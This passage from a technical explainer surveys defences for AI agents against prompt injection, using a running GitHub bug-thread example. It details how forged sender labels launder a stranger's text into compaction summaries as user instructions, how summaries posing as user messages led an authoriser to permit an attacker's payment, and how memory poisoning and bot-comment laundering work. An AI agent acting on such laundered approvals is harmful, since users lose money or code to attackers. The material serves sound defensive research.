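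For Mira's project, the most practical choice is probably to look up the original author where possible, drop quoted text that still ranks too low, and, when Mira starts the agent, show her what the filter dropped. She could then restore Sol's file with a thumbs-up on Sol's comment. The agent would receive her warning but not Max's instruction, and most runs would require no extra work from her.

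This would still not catch a message that Mira paraphrases. If she writes that Max wants the old date code removed, the filter correctly labels the sentence as hers, but an agent that reads carelessly could take it as her own request.

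## Summaries, memory and other text the agent writes

Agents often paraphrase other people. For example, a triage agent might read a thread with posts from a maintainer, a contributor and two strangers, then write a comment or note about it that another agent later reads. By then the software usually labels the text as the agent's own, or even as the user's, so an author filter has no record that the strangers contributed to it.

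| What the agent writes | Whom the software later treats as the author |
|---|---|
| A summary of a long session | Often the user |
| A note in long-term memory | The agent, often with no record of the source |
| A comment on GitHub | The bot account that posted it |
| A pull request | The account that opened it, until a merge gives it the highest level |

### What happens when the context window fills up

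A long session eventually produces more text than the context window can hold. The agent's software then *compacts* the session:

1. The software detects that the conversation is close to the model's limit.
2. It sends the earlier messages and tool results to a model, with a prompt that typically asks for exact names, numbers and unfinished work.
3. The model writes a summary.
4. The software removes the earlier text and inserts the summary, in many products as a user message.
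5. The agent continues, with the summary as its record of what happened before.

An author filter runs before the agent writes a summary or memory. Suppose Mira's agent has a threshold of `unapproved` and has read Cal's log. The filter allowed the agent to read Cal's text, but it didn't authorize Cal to give instructions in Mira's name. If the agent's summary enters the conversation as a user message, everything in it has the same authority as Mira's own instructions, including whatever the model kept of Max's quoted comment.

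Authorship can disappear as early as step 2. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the summarising code and prompts of nine open-source coding agents. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) turn the conversation into a single string, with a text label before each message naming its sender. The code did not neutralise imitation labels inside files and web pages, so a stranger's text could pass for a message from the user. The developers had assumed that only the software would write those labels.

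When Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval this way, the summaries recorded it as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of each agent's 15 trials. The attack never worked on the other four agents (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue), which send each message's role to the summarising model as a separate field. The attack's success depended mostly on the imitation label. In a separate test of pi's prompt, the same words succeeded 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it.

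Once a false approval was in a summary, further compaction did not remove it, and pi's results were the same after each of five rounds. The agent acted on the approval less often in longer sessions. It ran the attacker's harmless test command in five of five trials at about 26,000 tokens and in two of five at about 263,000. It acted on a genuine approval from the user at the same rates, so the decline came from caution about the command, not from detecting the forgery.

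Developers can fix the flaw by neutralising the labels or keeping roles in separate fields. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares whatever the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content.

### A summary in the user's place

Separate role fields protect the text going into the summary, but the software can still label the finished summary with the wrong author. Codex and Gemini CLI both resisted Dabirsiaghi's attack, but they can insert the summary as a user message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* studies how this affects an *authoriser*, a program outside the model that decides which tool calls the agent may make.

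The paper's main test case is Progent, which derives a list of permitted calls from the user's latest message. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request, so it permits only one transfer, the payment to the attacker.

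In the threat model, the attacker controls some data that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The attacker may also write to a store that the software later reads back, such as a memory file or saved session. The attacker knows the defence and the summarising prompt, but cannot change the code, the model or the user's messages. The researchers assume that the software correctly identifies each user message when it arrives and the summarising model is honest. An attack succeeds if the authoriser refuses a harmful call before compaction and allows it afterwards.

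The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. After each one, the latest user message was the summary. Developers could easily miss this in testing, because reading the latest user message returned the user's real words at 96.2% of request starts in the recorded Claude Code sessions.

The same banking tasks were run with the summary in different places to confirm that its position caused the problem. Progent named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 policies when the summary was a user message, but the identical text changed none of 28 policies when it was a tool result. Repeating the user's real request broadened 5 of 30 policies but never added the attacker's account.

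These tests used a version of Progent modified to derive a new policy for each request, which makes the policy vulnerable to later summaries. Progent's own integrations derive the policy once per session, so later summaries can't affect it. The researchers chose the modified version because it was more useful. With it, the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 two-task sessions, compared with only 7 of 60 when the policy was derived once per session.

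An ordinary mistake can have the same effect as an attack. The paper cites an August 2026 report from a Codex user in which a summary recorded the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation.

### The rent payment

The hardest case for the defence of reading summaries carefully is one in which the user has already given the right answer. The researchers tested it with a rent payment:

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
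2. The attacker's notice states a different account number as plain information, with no instruction to the agent.
3. The software compacts the session.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

| Model that wrote the policy | Policy derived from the summary allows the notice's account | Policy derived from the user's own messages allows it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
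| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

The summaries usually included both accounts, and the policy generator could not reliably identify which one the user had supplied. Using only the user's last message is not enough either, because "pay the rent" does not identify the recipient. Policies based on that message alone did not restrict the recipient in any session.

The figures count how often a policy permitted the payment, not how often an agent made it. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini as the agent under policies derived from the summary, it paid the account given in the notice in 33 of 80 runs.

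The result also depends on the user not having told the agent to follow the notice. In a variant where the user asked the agent to pay according to the notice, GPT-5.5 allowed the notice's account in 8 of 80 policies even when it read only the user's words. Allowing the account is a reasonable interpretation of that request, and the user would have to authenticate the notice some other way.

### Why summaries flag instructions but not false data

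Genuine bank records do not contain instructions to an AI agent, and the newer summarising models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, were good at spotting planted ones. They marked the attacker's text as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that included the account or address from an injected instruction.

Genuine rent notices contain account numbers, and in the rent test the same two models marked the false account in only 30 of 319 summaries. A better summarising prompt cannot help a model detect what the wording alone does not reveal.

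A warning in the summary helps when the model writes one. Among summaries that were written under products' own prompts and kept the attacker's details, the policy named those details in 7 of 230 cases with a warning and 349 of 536 without one. Some of that difference could come from the kind of text the model tends to add warnings to, so the researchers also inserted a warning sentence into otherwise unchanged summaries. This lowered the rate from 61% to 39%, a much smaller effect.

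Telling the model to leave account numbers out of the summary doesn't solve the problem either. With that instruction, the policy often left the recipient unrestricted, and it still permitted the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking runs.

### The witnessed-request gate

In the paper's remedy, the agent reads the summary, while the authoriser reads only the user's original messages. A *witnessed-request gate* protects those messages in three steps.

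**On arrival**, the software gives each user message a tag, called a witness, computed with a secret key that the agent cannot read:

wᵢ = MAC(session ‖ i ‖ origin ‖ text).

MAC stands for message authentication code, which only someone with the key can produce. The number i is the message's position in the session. A deployer can also authenticate output from particular tools.

**At compaction**, a trusted program copies the authenticated messages word for word and computes a second tag over the complete ordered list:

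σ = MAC(session ‖ b ‖ m ‖ r₁, …, rₘ).

Here b is the number of the compaction, m is the number of authenticated messages, and each r is a message with its witness.

Before deriving a policy, the gate checks every witness, the order of the list and whether all m messages are present. If any check fails, the authoriser permits no tool calls.

All three checks are necessary. Without witnesses, an attacker could add a forged message. Without the order check, they could replay an old but genuine request to pay someone. Without the count, they could remove the user's last message, which might be a cancellation.

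The researchers tested the gate on 40 attacked sessions:

| Policy derived from | Agent reads | Policies that allow the attacker's call | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
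| Gate | User's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, before compaction | Full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read the summary. With only 40 sessions, the true rate could still be several percent. The one attack in the fifth row had also succeeded without compaction.

Moving the summary into a tool result was enough to stop the attacks in this test too, and the agent completed only one fewer task than with the gate. The rent test supports the gate more strongly, because the user's latest message was not enough to identify the payee. Under the gate's policies, GPT-5.4-mini tried to pay the account in the notice 34 times, and the authoriser blocked every attempt.

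The researchers then attacked the gate directly in eight ways, including forging, replaying, reordering and deleting records. In all 608 trials, the authoriser received either the user's complete sequence of messages or nothing. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but cannot add words to the user's request.

OpenAI has deployed a simpler version of this separation in Guardian, which checks Codex's actions against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed summaries to the assistant. When the researchers added a false user request to saved summaries, the version before this change approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the version after it approved none. A similar filter that the researchers built worked as well as the gate while the messages stayed inside one program. It failed when the records passed through files that the agent could edit, which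 is the case where the secret key is useful.

The gate does not protect the agent itself, so a false statement in the summary can still influence anything the policy permits. Five or six of the 40 policies permitted the attacker's call because the user had not specified the recipient. The gate also authenticates anything the user pastes, and it distinguishes the user from everyone else but not Cal from Max. An agent working on the calendar bug would still need another way to remember which statements in its summary came from strangers.

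### Long-term memory

Compaction affects one session, but many agents also keep notes for later ones. Suppose a triage agent reads a comment from Max saying the calendar project has dropped the old date format, and saves this as a fact about the project. A month later, a coding agent with a high threshold reads the note and deletes the old code, although its filter never checked Max's comment.

Such an attack is called *memory poisoning*. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which text enters an agent's memory:

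- Something the agent reads tells it to remember a statement.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- The software saves a summary when a session ends or its context fills up.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

A stored procedure is especially risky because the agent carries out its steps. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as sound. A harmful step can then become more firmly established each time it runs without an error.

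Dash and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, another agent with persistent memory. On average, 50.46% of the attacks succeeded, meaning that the attacker's statement or a paraphrase of it ended up in memory. Agents that wrote to and consulted memory more readily were easier to attack. Existing defences against prompt injection missed some attacks because a false fact need not contain any instruction. The rent notice worked on summaries for the same reason.

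Checking notes when the agent reads them is often too late. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that the software must record where information came from when it writes the note, and must never treat information as more trustworthy because it has been reworded. Louck identifies three kinds of laundering, or ways to make untrusted text look trustworthy, that this rule has to stop: the agent paraphrases a stranger's text, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted sources appear to confirm each other.

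Louck's system assigns each note an origin based on the channel its information came through. Notes from users and trusted tools can justify a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform such an action but not justify it, and notes from untrusted sources can't authorise anything. A note derived from several sources is trusted only as much as the least trusted of them. An untrusted value can support an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user approves that exact action with a single-use token.

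In the calendar project, the agent could remember what Max wrote but could not delete the code on that basis alone. An author filter has no such middle option. The rule is easier to apply to a payment, where software can check one account number, than to a code change that draws on dozens of remarks.

Louck checked the design with a program that explored all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. In that model, no untrusted note caused a consequential action without confirmation or approval. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result to larger systems. In experiments with eight AI models, laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against other kinds of defence. It never succeeded against Louck's, and the models still completed all the legitimate tasks.

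Those guarantees depend on correct origin labels. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, the system still labels the tool's output as trusted, although requiring two confirmations limits the damage. The design also restricts only the agent's actions, not its answers, so a poisoned note can still mislead someone who asks the agent a question.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) also applies the principle that consolidating memories must not raise a source's authority. Its system links the record of origin to the specific values in a tool call, so a trusted note about one matter cannot authorise an unrelated action.

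### GitHub's separate memories

GitHub's Agentic Workflows keeps separate memories for different thresholds. According to GitHub's *Cache Memory*, an agent can read notes from runs with the same threshold or a higher one. A triage agent at `none` can therefore read notes saved by a coding agent at `approved`, but not vice versa. If notes conflict, the version from the higher threshold takes precedence.

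GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) dates the feature to 29 March but describes the reverse restriction, in which runs at lower levels cannot read notes from higher ones. Only the reference page's version would prevent poisoning. Projects lost their existing notes when they upgraded, because the system had no record of the level at which an agent had written them.

This amounts to giving each note the threshold of the run that wrote it, L(note) = m. The rule is cautious because everything the filter admitted to the run ranked at m or higher, so the note never ranks above its least trusted filtered source. It is also simple because nobody has to work out which sentence influenced which note.

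However, the rule depends on the filter's coverage. If Max's text reaches a run at `approved` by an unfiltered route, the run's notes still go into the `approved` memory. The separation also applies when a workflow sets a threshold, so a public project has another reason not to rely on the default.

Blocking Max afterwards can help. The memory's storage key includes a fingerprint of the filter's settings, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists blocked users among those settings, so blocking someone makes the next run start without the old notes. This discards useful notes too, but the project does not have to find the poisoned note.

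### When the agent's comments come from a trusted bot

Separate memories do not help if agents communicate through public comments. The triage agent in GitHub's maintenance guide can post comments. The guide also lists `github-actions`, the account that GitHub's automation normally uses, among the recognised bots whose posts start at `approved`.

In the calendar thread, this could undo the filter:

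1. A triage agent with a threshold of `none` reads all five items.
2. It posts a summary, which includes Max's request in cleaner prose.
3. The filter gives the summary a level of `approved` because a recognised bot posted it.
4. Mira's coding agent, with a threshold of `approved`, receives the summary.

The filter has removed Max's comment but let through a paraphrase of it. This can happen even if Max hasn't taken control of the triage agent, because an accurate summary of the thread would mention Max's request. The coding agent might then read the request as work that triage had accepted. If triage had also saved the claim somewhere the coding agent could read, it would appear to have two sources.

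GitHub Next's rule that an agent's output must not have higher integrity than the agent should prevent this. But when another agent reads a comment, the comment's level depends on its author's account. GitHub's published order of rules has no step for the threshold of the run that produced the comment. Unless the gateway has an undocumented check, the triage agent's lower integrity doesn't carry over to the comments it posts.

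A better rule for comments by agents would be

L(comment) = min(L(account), m),

where m is again the threshold of the run that wrote the comment. The triage summary would then rank as `none`. GitHub already has much of the information it needs, since GitHub describes a footer or other metadata that identifies the workflow and run behind each post. The filter should verify this against its own records, because anyone can copy a footer into a comment. Text that bypassed the filter during the run would need separate treatment, as it does for memory.

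Projects can reduce the risk without waiting for that change. A triage agent that can only choose from a fixed list of labels cannot pass on Max's sentence, though Max may still influence which label it chooses. The list should exclude any label that counts as approval. If maintainers want written summaries, the agent could post them from an account that the filter does not trust, as long as the account's role in the project doesn't raise its level again. Mira could then read the summary and give it a thumbs-up if she wanted the coding agent to have it. She would need to check it against the thread first, since a fluent summary doesn't show which parts came from Max.

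## Taint tracking and information flow control

An author filter checks text as it enters the context window but doesn't limit what the agent does after reading it. With *taint tracking*, the agent may read a stranger's text, but the software marks that text and everything derived from it as untrusted, and restricts what the agent can do with marked data. *Information flow control* is the wider field of systems that label data and use the labels to decide where the data may go.

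### Refusing to read, or reading and losing authority

Biba's integrity models include a rule for each approach. Under *strict integrity*, a program may not read data that ranks below it. Under the *low-water-mark* rule, the program may read the data, but its own level then drops to match. If L(agent) is the agent's current level, the rules are:

- **Strict integrity:** the agent may read x only if L(x) ≥ L(agent).
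- **Low-water mark:** the agent may read any x, after which L(agent) becomes min(L(agent), L(x)).

Biba's models also stop a program from changing data that ranks above it, so a program whose level has dropped can change less than before. An author filter applies Biba's strict integrity policy, with its threshold as the agent's level. The rule David C passes on, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, is a low-water-mark rule.

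Suppose Mira's agent starts at `approved` and needs that level to merge a change. A filter would keep the agent at `approved` but withhold Cal's log and Sol's test file. Under the low-water-mark rule, the agent could read all five items, but its level would drop to `none` and it could no longer merge anything.

According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, the LOMAC system applied the low-water-mark rule to ordinary operating systems in 2000 and had the same conflict between security and usefulness. A program that opens one untrusted file loses its powers, even if the file is unrelated to the program's later work.

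### Labels for integrity and secrecy

In decentralised information flow control, on which GitHub Next built its filter, every data item and every agent has two labels, each a set of tags. The integrity label I shows how trustworthy the data is. The secrecy label S shows which restricted sources it came from. Two rules govern reading and writing:

| | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read x if | I(x) ⊇ I(agent) | S(x) ⊆ S(agent) |
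| The agent may write to x if | I(x) ⊆ I(agent) | S(x) ⊇ S(agent) |

For integrity, the agent may read data only if the data has every tag the agent requires, and may write to a place only if the agent has every tag that place requires. Secrecy works in the opposite direction. An agent needs a private repository's tag to read from it, and once the agent has that tag, it can't post to a public issue, which lacks the tag.

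GitHub's filter removes items that fail the reading rule. The gateway software also has a mode that applies the low-water-mark rule to sets of tags. It lets the agent read an item that fails the reading rule, then removes any integrity tag the item lacks from the agent's labels and adds the item's secrecy tags.

Data can affect an action through two kinds of flow. In an *explicit flow*, the data or something computed from it becomes part of the action, as when the agent copies Sol's calendar file into a test. In an *implicit flow*, the data affects which action the agent takes without appearing in it. For example, Sol's comment might lead the agent to label the issue "date bug", which contains none of Sol's words. Software that tracks only copied text would miss Sol's influence on the label.

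### Combining labels

When a result draws on several inputs, its label must be at least as restrictive as each of theirs. If trust has ordered levels, a result z made from x and y gets the lower one:

L(z) = min(L(x), L(y)).

If the software instead records what each author may do, the result gets only the permissions they share:

P(z) = P(x) ∩ P(y).

Suppose Mira may label issues, comment and merge changes, while Sol may only comment. For an action that both influenced,

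{label, comment, merge} ∩ {comment} = {comment}.

After reading Sol's test file at Mira's request, the agent may comment on the crash but not merge a fix. If the maintainers had also barred Sol from commenting, the agent could do none of the three.

One author's permissions don't always include all of another's. A volunteer might be able to label and comment, while a release bot can comment and push code. When both influence an action, the agent may only comment, which is less than either could do alone. Ranking authors on a single scale can't express this, because the agent would get all the permissions of the lower-ranked author.

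The rule also interferes with triage. An agent that reads Sol's bug report to label it acts partly under Sol's influence, and Sol doesn't have permission to label anything, so the rule, applied strictly, stops the agent from labeling the report. A project that wants automatic triage has to permit some limited influence, for instance by letting a stranger's text affect which of five harmless labels the agent chooses.

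### Requiring everyone's permission

Conflux, the defence that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose, applies the intersection rule to an organisation's existing permissions. For a proposed action a, the *decision context* DC(a) contains everyone whose recorded text reached the model, along with anyone who supplied a part of the action that matters for permission. Conflux allows the action only if

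P(u, a) holds for every u in DC(a),

where P(u, a) means that person u may currently take action a. If the record doesn't show who wrote one of the inputs, Conflux refuses. The model has no say in the check, so a persuasive injection can't talk its way past it.

Conflux keeps each person's identity, whereas the low-water-mark rule reduces them all to one level. Conflux can therefore trust the volunteer for labelling but not for merging.

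Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux never executes a covered action if someone who influenced it lacked permission for it. The theorem depends on five assumptions:

- Every covered action goes through the check.
- The record includes everyone who influenced the action, and copying a text never removes its original author.
- The running software applies the rule correctly.
- The software executes exactly the action it checked, under permissions that are still current.
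- The decision context is known and contains at least one person.

Mira's reply violates the second assumption because GitHub records her as the only author of a comment that is half Max's words. An agent that had read only her messages could merge a change that Max asked for, and Conflux would find that everyone on record had permission. Conflux therefore needs a solution to quoted text as much as an author filter does.

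Conflux also allows harm that requires no special permission. Anyone may comment on a public thread, so Max's text can still influence what the agent posts there. The theorem does not cover messages, which Conflux leaves to separate rules about who may see what.

**Reading order.** Adding a person to the decision context can only remove permitted actions. If X and Y are sets of people,

X ⊆ Y implies Permitted(Y) ⊆ Permitted(X).

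The order of work therefore matters. An agent can label Mira's issue, then open Sol's comment and reply to it. If it opens the comment first, it can no longer add the label. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest postponing reads of untrusted content or doing them in an isolated branch of the run.

An example in the paper shows how easily such a plan can go wrong. Two people each write a document, and each may take one action that the other may not. If the agent reads both documents before acting, both actions are blocked. The paper treats it as acceptable for the agent to read one document, take the action its author may take, and then do the same with the other document. But under the paper's rule, the first document's author still counts as an influence on the second action, so Conflux would refuse it. The agent needs a separate branch for each document and its action.

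Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested Conflux on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. They used only tasks in which the agent reads, so the tests can't measure whether the rule stops harmful actions or how many useful ones it blocks. They do not claim that agents remain useful under Conflux.

A separate test, with no language model, used 351 constructed cases of delegated work, of which 208 could be completed safely. The rule wrongly refused 35 of the 208 when the record listed everyone who might have written each input, but none when it listed only the actual contributors. This difference matters for shared documents, where software often has a list of who can edit a file but no record of who wrote a particular sentence.

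### How one comment restricts a whole run

Software can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but any part of a language model's input may influence any part of its output, and the output doesn't reliably show which parts did. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore give a model's response the combined label of everything in its context. One stranger's comment then restricts every later action in the run, including actions the comment didn't influence.

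The researchers measured how the checks affected performance on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. To test security, they paired each task with every injection task from the same setting, drawing on 36 injection tasks in all. They marked a field, such as the body of an email, as untrusted everywhere if any injection targeted it. Once untrusted text had entered the context, the software blocked consequential actions such as payments. No attacks succeeded with these checks, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent without them.

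The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. FIDES is the researchers' own design.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. When a tool returns data that would lower the context's level, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to other tools without seeing the contents. In the calendar project, this could work as follows:

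1. The software stores Sol's calendar file in a variable.
2. The main model asks a tool to save the variable's contents as a test file and run the program on it.
3. The software hides the resulting error message too, because it derives from Sol's file.
4. A second model, which has no tools, reads the error message and picks the function that failed from a list of the project's own functions.
5. The main model receives the function's name and inspects the code.

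The agent has learned where the fault is without the main model reading anything Sol wrote. A malicious file could at worst use this route to send the agent to the wrong function. FIDES includes the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, while still rejecting free text. The same method would let a triage agent choose a label for a stranger's report. But Costa and colleagues left such restricted answers out of their benchmark runs, so the results don't show how well they work.

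If the main model needs the full text, it can open the variable, and its context then becomes untrusted.

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the gain was 16 points. With GPT-4o, FIDES had no advantage on travel tasks. Many travel tools didn't require a trusted context, so the checks barely affected the ordinary agent, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. Using o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, and today's much stronger models would probably do better.

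Even so, average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES on GPT-4o. Some of the failed tasks should fail under the policy. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison understates the value of the checks. Many real agents ask a person before any consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break the policy. They counted how many approvals agents would need to complete AgentDojo tasks. Basic label checks reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5, and agents completed just as many tasks.

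The paper's agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an untrusted email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

These runs contained no attacks, and the count assumed that the user would approve every request. An endorsement gives up more protection than a single approval does. If Mira endorsed the whole calendar thread without noticing Max's comment, the agent would regain its full authority while Max's instruction was still in its context.

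### Checking each part of an action

A single action can legitimately combine trusted and untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague, the page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a rule based only on whether an action contains untrusted data cannot allow this email without also allowing one whose recipient came from the page.

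Their system, PACT, gives each part of an action a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role a minimum level of trust. It also records where every value came from. When it combines two values with origins O₁ and O₂ and trust levels τ₁ and τ₂, the result has

origins O₁ ∪ O₂ and trust min(τ₁, τ₂).

PACT then checks each part separately. A recipient must come from the user or a more trusted source, while a message body may come from a web page. Because the origins accumulate, summarising or reformatting a page does not hide where its contents came from. In a controlled test, switching off this tracking across steps reduced the share of attacks that PACT stopped from 100% to 80%.

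In 17 constructed scenarios, with every origin recorded correctly, PACT allowed all the legitimate actions and blocked all the attacks. A more realistic test used AgentDojo, with software assigning the roles and inferring the origins. On the three strongest of the five models, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a defence.

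The evidence on security is limited because the test counted only 27 injection tasks, and the same three models resisted 24 to 26 of them with no defence. PACT therefore achieved its perfect score by stopping only one to three more attacks per model. For the two other models, the paper's text reports 96.3% security, but its table reports 100%.

Fan and colleagues' comparison with FIDES also needs caution, because Costa and colleagues' design can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as judging each action as a whole, and they report that their own version of it let attacks through. Both systems can treat the recipient and the message differently, and PACT contributes a general set of roles for doing so.

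The main practical difficulty is labelling. On 20 real tools, PACT's software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4%. Random mistakes in the roles did limited damage, but when the researchers labelled every target as content, security fell to 40%.

Roles are also less helpful for code. PACT doesn't protect against harmful text in a part of an action that may contain untrusted content. In an email, that part is a message for someone to read, but in a code edit it's a program that a computer will run, so the agent can't treat Max's text as harmless just because Mira chose the file it goes into.

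*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system that compares what an agent did with what the user authorised. It builds two graphs. One records where the agent got the values it used, and the other sets out the expected tools and the permitted source of each important value. A separate model writes the second graph from the user's request and the list of tools, before any outside text can influence it. If the user asks for a flight, the flight number must come from the flight search, so AuthGraph rejects a number that an attacker planted in a hotel listing.

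On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1%, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, successful attacks fell from 39% to 2% and completed tasks from 53% to 51%. These drops in task completion are much smaller than FIDES's, but AuthGraph uses language models for some of its comparisons, so it can't offer the same guarantee.

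AuthGraph identifies the source of data by the tool that returned it, so if an attacker corrupts the flight search itself, the false number passes its check. The calendar thread would cause the same problem. One tool returns all five items, so Mira's issue and Max's comment would have the same source, and AuthGraph would need a record of their authors to tell them apart.

### Why integrity labels don't keep secrets

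Integrity concerns who may influence the agent, and secrecy concerns who may learn what the agent knows. Data can have any combination of the two:

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The calendar program's merged code | A maintainer's plan for fixing an unannounced security flaw |
| **Untrusted** | Max's comment | A stranger's confidential report of a flaw |

An author filter can exclude everything in the bottom row, but it admits the maintainer's plan whenever the maintainer meets the threshold. The filter doesn't then stop the agent from posting the plan in a public thread. Filtering out strangers means fewer people can ask the agent for a secret, but the agent can still reveal one by mistake when everyone involved is honest.

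Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) gives such a case. Alex asks an agent to answer unread email. Priya has sent Alex some unpublished sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about sales. After reading both messages, the agent can write only text whose permitted readers are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it may not send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into the original message, the intersection would include Marco and the agent could reply on its own. Neither email contains an attack, and raising an integrity threshold would not help, because Priya is a trusted colleague.

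GitHub's filter can't stop such leaks because, according to GitHub Next, Agentic Workflows tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the guide to the gateway software, does describe a secrecy check, separate from the integrity threshold, on the places an agent writes to. Each place has a list of the secrecy tags it accepts. But the guide recommends matching that list to the repositories the agent may read, so if the agent may read every repository, the list includes every tag. With those settings, the check would let a private file through to a public comment, which is consistent with GitHub Next's account.

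A stricter secrecy check would still leave implicit flows, where someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might infer something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES can prevent explicit leaks. Preventing implicit flows would essentially mean forbidding the agent to write anything public after it reads anything secret, which they consider too restrictive for practical use.

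### Using a filter and taint tracking together

The table compares the two policies on the calendar thread, for an agent that starts at `approved`.

| | Author filter | Low-water-mark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sol's test file | The agent never sees it | The agent can use it |
| Merging a fix | Allowed | Not allowed after the agent reads a stranger's comment |
| Max's own comment | The agent never sees it | The agent reads it with a stranger's authority |
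| Max's words in Mira's reply | The agent reads them with full authority | The agent reads them with a stranger's authority, because it has also read Max's comment |
| A stranger's false statement | The agent never sees it | The agent may believe it and repeat it |

The low-water-mark rule handles Mira's reply better only because other comments in the thread have already lowered the agent's level. If the thread contained only Mira's two messages, the agent would read Max's quoted words with full authority under either policy.

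Taint tracking, like Louck's memory design, is weak against false statements. If Max falsely says the project has dropped the old date format, taint tracking stops the agent from deleting the code for it on his word, but the agent can still repeat the claim in its diagnosis of the crash, and Mira may act on it. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only changed the wording of a message, and they note that a planted email could make the isolated model return an empty summary. A filter prevents the people it excludes from influencing the agent's actions or its answers, but it doesn't protect against a maintainer's mistakes.

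A project can combine the policies by setting one threshold m for reading and another, k(a), for each action a:

- The agent may read x if L(x) ≥ m.
- It may take action a if everything it has read ranks at k(a) or higher.

If no action has a threshold above m, this is an ordinary author filter, because the agent never reads anything that would make it lose an action. If m is the lowest level, this is a low-water-mark system. Mira might set m to `unapproved`, let the agent propose changes at that level and require `approved` for anything that uses the project's stored keys. The agent could then read Cal's log and propose a fix, but it would lose access to the keys. If Mira gave the log a thumbs-up, the agent could read it and keep that access.

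Author levels would also make taint tracking more precise. Microsoft describes how GitHub's server for connecting agents marks every issue from a public repository as untrusted when the labelling feature is on. Mira's agent would therefore become tainted by reading the bug report she wrote for it. Costa and colleagues found a similar problem in an AgentDojo task that asked for a password-reset link. FIDES failed to return the right link because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

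Microsoft has added taint tracking to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot has experimental support for taint tracking, but enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. If it were given the integrity levels that GitHub's filter already computes, the agent could read Mira's issue without losing any authority.

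## Capability systems

A capability system limits an agent from the start to the access its task needs, so the limit doesn't depend on what the agent reads. Taint tracking, by contrast, reduces what an agent may do once it has read untrusted text.

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. In 1960s designs for shared computers, the operating system kept a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the computation could read it, change it or run it as a program.

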